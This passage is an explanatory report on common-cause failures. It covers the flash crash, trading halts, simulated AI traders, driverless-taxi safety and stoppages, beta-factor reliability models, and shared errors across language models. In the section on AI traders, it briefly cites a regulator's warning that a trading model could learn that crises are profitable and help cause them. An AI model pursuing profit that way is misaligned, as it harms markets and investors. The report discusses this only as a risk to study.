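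Prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash by spoofing, or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, his program's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell E-minis and contributed to an extreme imbalance. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to the CFTC. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed". His program had run for more than four hours that day, and he cancelled its orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The orders may have weakened the market beforehand, but they don't explain the timing of the collapse.

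Another study, *The Flash Crash* by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, emphasises the traders who normally keep prices aligned by buying on one exchange and selling on another. If they withdraw, a large seller can reach only the buyers on its own exchange. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The researchers call their evidence suggestive.

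Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous three days. These traders and slower ones who played a similar role never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing any one high-frequency trading program would therefore probably have revealed nothing unusual. To detect the risk, regulators would have had to simulate the market with all the programs running and a very large seller.

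### Trading halts and price bands

A *trading halt* stops trades for a set time but usually lets traders enter and cancel orders, so that buyers can return. A *price band* blocks trades outside a range around recent prices. The SEC announced soon after the flash crash that exchanges were proposing a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10 percent in five minutes.

American exchanges later combined the two measures. For most shares in large companies, the band normally extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day.

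Most of the evidence for halts comes from individual episodes. CME credits the five-second pause with starting the recovery in 2010, and the timing supports this, although prices might have been about to recover anyway. A halt that covers only one exchange can make matters worse. According to CME Group's separate account of the incident, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture the same afternoon, but orders went to other exchanges, possibly with fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling.

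Halts that cover every exchange have also caused trouble. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC's count. This made it hard to work out what some funds were worth, because the shares they held weren't trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after four trading days, two of which had ended early because of the halts. A 5 percent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day, so investors had a reason to sell before they lost the chance.

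The United States halted its whole stock market four times in March 2020 without a similar breakdown, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Halts seem most useful when programs are driving prices away from what investors think shares are worth, and less useful when investors have a good reason to sell, as they did at the start of the pandemic.

A halt also can't replace limits inside each firm. In Knight's case, a halt triggered only by a 10 percent price move would apparently have left most of the 154 stocks trading while the firm's losses kept growing.

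### Would AI traders all sell at once?

The firms in the flash crash had mostly written or bought their own programs. If many firms instead gave the same news to the same AI model, their decisions could become more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis, which would make the crisis worse. Dependence on a few AI suppliers would increase this risk. The committee also said that a model could learn that crises are profitable and then help to cause them.

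Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada base their argument on investors' choice in a crisis to stay or run. Staying may be best if others stay, but if others are about to run, the first to sell gets the best price. AI systems that reason alike could all reach the same answer very quickly. If they stay, they may buy as prices fall and calm the market. If they run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how similarly the systems behave.

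As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have traced a market crash to trading programs based on language models, so evidence about their behaviour comes mainly from simulations. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Hansen and Seung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models in an experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

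In the simplest version, the price adjusts after every trade, so traders don't profit from copying earlier trades. Suppose the first trader gets a good hint and buys, which raises the price from 50 to 70. A second trader with a bad hint now has one hint in each direction, so they should value the asset at 50 and sell at 70, even though the first trader bought.

The language models did this more reliably than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the results as follows.

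| | Language models | Financial professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 61–97 percent of the time | 46–51 percent |
| Ignored it and followed the crowd | 0–9 percent of decisions | About 20 percent |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because participants could also do nothing or trade against the crowd. How independently the models traded depended partly on their instructions. Hansen and Lee found that models told explicitly to maximise profit would follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, and a trading firm is likely to give that instruction. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that herding increases the risk of extreme losses whether or not it is rational for the individual trader. It adds that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

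The Bank of England's concern would remain even if there were no herding. The experiment gives traders separate hints, but ten funds that use one model to interpret the same announcement may in effect share a single hint. If the model follows that hint, the funds will act together without copying one another. Ten independent hints that are each wrong 30 percent of the time will all be wrong together about six times in a million, while a single shared hint will be wrong for all ten funds 30 percent of the time.

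Other simulations have produced conflicting results about how sensibly language models trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested markets made up of one model and markets that mixed several. Prices typically stayed near the asset's fundamental value, the amount its expected payments justify, and the models seldom produced the booms and busts common among human participants. But the models' final holdings varied less in value than people's, which suggests that they used less varied strategies. Such a market could be calmer on most days but have too few buyers when its traders all decide to sell.

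*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, and that they tended to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long, as people often do. They also acted on their expectations very consistently. A human investor who expects a fall may hesitate or forget to sell, which gives others time to buy. AI traders would remove some of that delay. The paper also found that changing the traders' instructions could alter these habits considerably, which gives firms a way to correct them. However, many firms could end up using the same popular set of instructions.

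Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared a wide range of models and found that they behaved very differently in the same kind of market. This weakens the case that AI traders will inevitably act alike, but they could still do so if most firms choose the same model. The results also come from simplified markets, without the borrowing, customer withdrawals and risk limits that can force a real fund to sell regardless of what its model recommends.

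A firm considering an AI trader could run many copies of it in a simulated market and give them all the same bad news. It should repeat the test with several models and with some human traders, then measure how many sell in the first minute and who is left to buy. Testing one copy against past prices can't show this, because past prices don't react to its trades.

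## Driverless taxis: fewer crashes and whole fleets stopped

Evidence about AI traders comes mainly from simulations, but driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and the Chinese company Baidu run fleets with nobody at the wheel. Machine-learning software does the driver's whole job, though it can send questions to remote staff. The cars have driven far enough for researchers to estimate how many injuries are prevented by replacing human drivers, and officials have recorded what happens when many of the cars stop at once.

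### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that the cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 percent less frequent, with about three instead of 58.

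Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using a method they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and counted them regardless of who was at fault. For the human drivers, they started with police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways. Federal research suggests that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they raised the human rate to account for these. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense parts of a city generally have more crashes per mile.

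Without the first adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies much more by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
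| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the main result. It covers 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo raises the human count to include unreported crashes, whereas this study reduces Waymo's count to crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Deciding which crashes qualified meant reading the description of every incident and involved some guesswork. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81 percent lower for those with injuries. Its cars very rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. Other vehicles ran into them more often, though apparently less often than they ran into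 human drivers.

Both comparisons are with drivers on average, including drunk and distracted ones. A comparison with sober professionals would be more useful to a taxi company, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

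Empty cars explain part of the difference. In Teoh and colleagues' sample of crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. However, crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 percent in Waymo's figures, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Extra traffic could also offset some of the benefit, but at these rates Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced to cancel all of it.

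There is much less evidence about deaths. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so finding none in 50 million Waymo miles shows very little. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The results come from cities with little snow and apply to only one company, because the others publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across companies. Its findings are consistent with the large reductions at junctions, but the method can't show whether any company crashes less often than people do.

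### The stoppage in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go taxis began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China (Caixin Global, 2026). The local fleet had more than 1,000 taxis in late 2024, according to the same report. Police said at least 100 stopped, according to Firstpost. It isn't clear whether the others kept running or were parked.

Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police said nobody was hurt, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped taxis.

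Some passengers reached help much faster than others. One passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw a message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, and an agent soon answered, blamed a network fault and let him get out. Another said his emergency calls kept being cut off and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

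The police blamed a "system failure". According to an unofficial account in an earlier article on the same site, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings of an investigation, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause.

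If the unofficial account is right, each car did what its designers intended, as the German solar inverters did at 50.2 Hz. But stopping was a poor safe state on a main road at night because other drivers kept moving, whereas nearby trains on a railway would also stop. A draft national standard completed in June would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection without remote help. A car could then continue to a safe place to park, although every car would also use the same software to find one.

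The regulatory response lasted far longer than the fault. Baidu suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day and reopened it only in August, in a few outlying districts. China also suspended new permits for driverless taxis until July (San Vicente 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), so Baidu's failure held up its competitors as well.

### San Francisco's power cut

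On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the car also sends a request to remote staff and waits for them to confirm that it may proceed. Staff normally answer quickly. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind.

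The following timeline combines Waymo's account, from a filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), with the account of the city's emergency services, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
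| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. Some later accounts are wrong about the scale. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, appears to have counted stops as cars when it refers to over 1,500 stalled taxis.

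Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that some were due to ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. But Waymo hasn't said how many such stops occur on a normal Saturday, so outsiders can't tell how many were due to the power cut. The city, which counted specific complaints, recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before.

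The cars took up emergency workers' time when they had little to spare. The city's 911 operators received about 40 percent more calls than usual, most of them not about the cars. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stopped cars also blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven places. SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down, but it admits it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

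Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That explanation fits the surge after 5 p.m., but not the car already in the firefighters' way at 2:20. A shared failure turns into a cascade when stopped cars block one another. Stanford CIS notes that some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

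Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut but may do little in an earthquake that also damages roads and phone networks. Waymo also needs enough staff to answer many requests at once, and at a hearing in March it declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker.

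### One crash can stop a fleet

A crash involving one car can also stop a whole fleet. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

Police can deal with a human taxi driver who injures somebody as an individual, but when software causes the injury, every car running it may have the same fault, and a single crash can end a whole service. A regulator could respond less drastically by limiting where the cars may go. If several driverless taxis entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, for example, the regulator could bar the fleet from freeways and let it keep running on city streets. Waymo's 82 percent figure can't be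 used to judge whether such a ban made travel safer, because it excludes freeway driving. Some passengers would presumably make the same trips with human drivers, whose risk of a crash on freeways might be higher or lower than that of the driverless taxis.

### Weighing injuries against stoppages

An injury rate per mile includes only some of the harm from stoppages. If another driver hits a stopped Waymo car and someone is hurt, Waymo counts the crash. But if the driver swerves around the car and hits a cyclist, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records leave out such crashes for human drivers too, so the rule is fair for ordinary driving. The rate also leaves out harm to patients when stopped cars delay their ambulances.

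Even if these injuries counted, they would barely change the average. Ten more injury crashes would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 81 percent. In November 2026 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than human drivers', according to Gasgoo (2026). A stoppage that hurt nobody would not change that figure, whatever its basis.

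The same arithmetic favours the taxis. Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and the known effects of the San Francisco stoppage are far smaller than that. On the evidence so far, replacing drivers with Waymo's software has very probably reduced injuries overall, even after allowing for stoppages. The main doubt is about a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as an earthquake in a city with many more driverless cars. A few evenings of stoppages are too little evidence to estimate how likely or harmful that would be.

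Whether driverless taxis reduce serious harm overall depends partly on how many ambulances are delayed when a fleet stops, as an invented example shows. Suppose the taxis cover 100 million miles a year in one city and prevent about 20 crashes with deaths or serious injuries, in line with Waymo's figures. Suppose also that the whole fleet stops once every two years, each stoppage delays 50 ambulances, and one delay in ten causes serious harm. The stoppages would then seriously harm two or three people a year, far fewer than the taxis save. If each stoppage delayed 500 ambulances, 25 people a year would be seriously harmed, and the benefit would be gone. San Francisco documented one delayed ambulance, but its records were incomplete.

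To replace these guesses, a city would need the time, place and length of every stop, and whether the car blocked a lane. It could compare these with the routes of ambulances and fire engines, and ask doctors how much harm the delays did. San Francisco has asked the regulator to make the data on stops public. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo first withheld its figures for the power cut as trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later but still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. The city would also need to estimate the delay human drivers would have caused, because they too cause jams when traffic lights are out, and only the additional delay counts against the taxis.

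The electricity company with 20 control rooms could collect such data from the start. If it judged its AI agents only by serious errors per switching job, an agent that froze halfway through a storm might have a perfect record. The company should also log every job an agent leaves unfinished and every minute it waits for a dispatcher, and keep the same records for its dispatchers before the change.

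## Estimating how often everything fails at once

A driverless taxi company can count its crashes every month, but its whole fleet may stop only once in several years, or never. Similarly, an electricity company with AI agents in 20 control rooms could count separate errors, but it would have to use calculation, experiments on other software, and judgement to estimate the chance that all the agents will fail at once.

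### Equal averages and unequal dangers

Suppose that on a bad day, such as one with a severe storm, each room's agent has a 1 percent chance of failing, meaning that it stops and leaves the switching to the dispatchers. On average, 0.2 of the 20 agents fail on such a day, whether they fail independently or always together, because the average depends only on each agent's chance of failing. But the chance that all 20 fail on the same bad day is 1 percent if they always fail together and practically zero if they fail independently.

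| On a bad day | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that fail | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 percent |

If the agents fail independently, at least one fails on about one bad day in five or six, and the failure nearly always affects only one or two rooms. If they share failures, all 20 stop on one bad day in 100 and none stop on the other 99. A manager who judged the agents by how often anything went wrong would prefer the fleet with shared failures.

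The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is not credible, though, because it comes from multiplying together 20 probabilities of 0.01, which is valid only if the rooms fail independently. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that a single cause would stop every agent, the true figure would be at least 10⁻⁹, which is 10³¹ times larger.

### The beta-factor model

Real fleets fall between the two columns. The most widely used model for these cases is the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model splits a unit's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that also disables the other units. The beta factor, *β*, is the second group's share of the total.

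Take two redundant channels, such as two computers of which either can do the job alone, and let each fail with probability *p*. The shared part of that probability is *βp* and the separate part is (1 − *β*)*p*. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail separately:

*P*(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second about 0.0001, so the chance that both channels fail is about 0.0006. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate 0.0001. Although only one failure in 20 has a shared cause, shared causes account for about five-sixths of the cases where both fail.

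With a beta factor of 0.05, adding a third channel lowers the chance of all channels failing only from six in 10,000 to five in 10,000, because the shared cause disables the third channel too. If failures were independent, the chance would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Once *β* is much larger than *p*, an engineer gains more by removing shared causes than by adding equipment.

For the 20 rooms, the same values give a chance of about 0.0005 that every agent stops, or one day in 2,000. If the true beta factor is 0.5, the chance is one in 200. The result is nearly proportional to *β*, so it can be no more reliable than the value chosen for *β*.

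The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, so it can't represent events like the Polish signalling failure of 2022, which stopped 19 of 33 control centres. Nuclear analysts often use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for failures that affect exactly two units, exactly three, and so on. It is more realistic but needs more data.

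### Choosing a value for beta

Rausand and Lundteigen list three ways to choose the beta factor, *β*: expert judgement, checklists and records of past failures. One checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, grades a system on eight points, including the separation of the units, their similarity, the complexity of the design and the quality of staff training. Each grade carries a score, and the total divided by 50,000 is *β*, which ranges from 0.001 for the best possible system to 0.30 for the worst.

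The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a longer checklist of 37 questions, which gives values of 0.5 to 5 percent for the computers that make decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses may not change the result.

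These ranges suit equipment that mostly wears out. Two pumps of the same design corrode at different rates and usually break on different days. Software doesn't wear out, and identical copies have the same defects. On the Humphreys checklist, a system with the worst grade for similarity and the best for everything else would get a beta factor of about 0.036, meaning that about 3.6% of its failures would be shared. But if 20 copies of an agent received the same misleading input, nearly all of their failures might be shared.

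Values don't transfer well even between kinds of hardware. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data that Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC collect from American nuclear plants. Its starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher than the average for all components, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent lower. New data are also becoming scarce. The plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and just two of the 13 were complete failures. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes the estimates harder to update.

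When one digital system controls many components, Ma and colleagues advise analysts to trace in their model which equipment would fail if that system did, rather than use a parameter like *β*. The electricity company can do this with its inventory of shared items. It can estimate roughly how often a cloud provider's data centres go down from the provider's record, and it can find out in advance when a security certificate expires. It would then need *β* only for the shared causes nobody had thought of. For an unfamiliar learned model, those might still be most of the shared causes.

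A shared defect causes simultaneous failures only if a trigger also reaches many rooms at once. If every agent misreads the same rare arrangement of switches, but that arrangement occurs in one room at a time, the failures will be separate and the company can correct the defect after the first. Updates, dates, regional storms and central data feeds can affect all the rooms within minutes. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, a conceptual paper by He and Yu (2026), gives an invented example in which three monitoring agents from one model family mistake a brief timeout for broken hardware and switch to backup equipment. The company should therefore estimate how often a common trigger occurs and what share of the agents would respond to it wrongly.

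### Why separately written programs fail together

The obvious remedy for copied defects is to use different software in different control rooms. Engineers have tried a version of this, called N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams separately write programs to do the same job, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three programs is wrong once in 100 runs and they fail independently, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000.

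Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the share of all the programs that competent teams might write that would fail on a particular input. If an engineer picks two programs at random and gives both that input, the chance that both fail is *θ*². To get the overall chance, one averages *θ*² over all the inputs the programs will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so with *p* as the average chance of failure:

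*P*(both fail) = *p*² + Var(*θ*)

The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. Suppose no program fails on 90 percent of switching jobs, and each program has an independent 10 percent chance of failing on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01, so if failures were independent across all jobs, two programs would both fail on one job in 10,000. Because the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1², or one in 1,000. If instead every program failed on the same 1 percent of jobs and no others, the two would always fail together, on one job in 100. The variance is zero only if every job is equally hard, which is never true of real work.

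Voting can make errors more likely on hard inputs. If 60 percent of programs get an input wrong, a majority vote among three programs chosen at random will be wrong about 65 percent of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning also applies to people, because dispatchers in different cities find the same situations hard.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that deliberately using different development methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In their version, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance, and it is small if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A language model paired with a short list of fixed rules should therefore give more protection than two language models, if the rules cover the cases where the model is likely to fail.

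### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

The best-known test of independence came a year after Eckhardt and Lee's report. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then went through a million more.

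Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The paper's statistics imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not to an unclear specification. The first common failures they examined all involved programs from both universities. In a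 questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson say that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it is less reliable than theory predicts. Supporters of the technique still criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

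Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. More than half of those 48 never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs, written by models from different companies, drew the wrong circle around three points.

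The researchers then tested majority voting with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But many groups failed about 419 tests, which suggests that voting removed most of the separate mistakes and left the shared one. A company that used voting would have fewer incidents, but a larger proportion of them would be failures its safeguards couldn't catch.

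In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24 percent when the same model had written all five. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, but the last finding suggests that a company may do little to make its agents different by giving each room its own instructions.

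### How often language models make the same mistake

Engineers can test code before they use it, but an agent in a control room decides as situations arise, so experiments in which models answer questions directly may be a closer comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

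| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more than other pairs on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when small models estimated quantities. Buying from two vendors may therefore reduce the agents' shared mistakes less than the company expects, although it would still protect against one vendor's faulty update.

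Kim and colleagues' 60 percent is the share of joint failures in which both models gave the same wrong answer, so it would be wrong to use it as a beta factor. Suppose two agents each fail in ten of 1,000 simulated switching jobs, fail together in five, and give the same wrong command in three of those five. Kim and colleagues' measure would be three out of five, or 60 percent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the matching errors by all cases where at least one model was wrong, which here gives three out of 15, or 20 percent. The figure closest to a beta factor is the share of one agent's failures that coincide with the other's, which here is five out of ten, or 50 percent. This share includes joint failures in which the wrong commands differ, since those can also black out two towns.

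Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement between models, because a well-written wrong option can mislead them all. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

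A company can't work out how often its entire fleet will fail at once by studying pairs of agents. Suppose agents A and B each fail on half of all days, independently of each other. If agent C fails on the days when A and B both fail or both work, all three fail together on a quarter of days. If C instead fails on the days when exactly one of them fails, all three never fail together. In both cases, any two of the agents fail independently of each other.

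Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 5.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with about 2.1 percent predicted from how often pairs erred together. When Chen asked a set of science questions without multiple-choice answers, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7 percent, perhaps because none could get a question right by guessing.

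The mathematics result rests on only 17 questions, and the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. An error in the answer key would make every model appear wrong on that question. In the study of small models, removing suspect questions changed the results little, but a few bad questions would matter more among 17. Newer models will get more of the questions right, so the failure rates will go out of date faster than the finding that pairs of models are a poor guide to the whole group.

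None of these studies tested switching jobs. They are good evidence that agents built on different models would not fail independently, but they don't provide a beta factor. The company could get a rough one from its own simulator by giving several candidate agents the same difficult jobs and recording which jobs each one fails. It should also test the agent it already uses, running it with each room's own network data, because identical copies may fail on different jobs when their data differ.

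### What years without a failure can prove

Each year the agents are in service, 20 control rooms provide 20 room-years of evidence about errors that strike one room at a time, but only one fleet-year (one year of operation of the whole fleet) of evidence about failures that strike them all at once. Adding another 20 rooms with the same software would double the room-years but leave the fleet-years unchanged.

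A run of clean years can still put an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of a fleet-wide failure is *q* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* at which such a long clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The approximation is poor for the first few years, so the table gives the exact values too.

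| Fleet-years without a fleet-wide failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No useful value | 95 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 | 30 percent | 26 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 1.0 percent |

After ten perfect years, the company could rule out little more than fleet-wide failures as frequent as one every four years. To show from experience alone that such failures happen less than once a century, it would need 300 years without one. These are upper bounds, and the true risk after ten clean years may be tiny. But a vendor who cites 200 trouble-free room-years has only ten fleet-years of evidence about fleet-wide failure. The German solar inverters had accumulated far more than 200 unit-years before anyone noticed that they would disconnect together if the grid frequency reached 50.2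 hertz.

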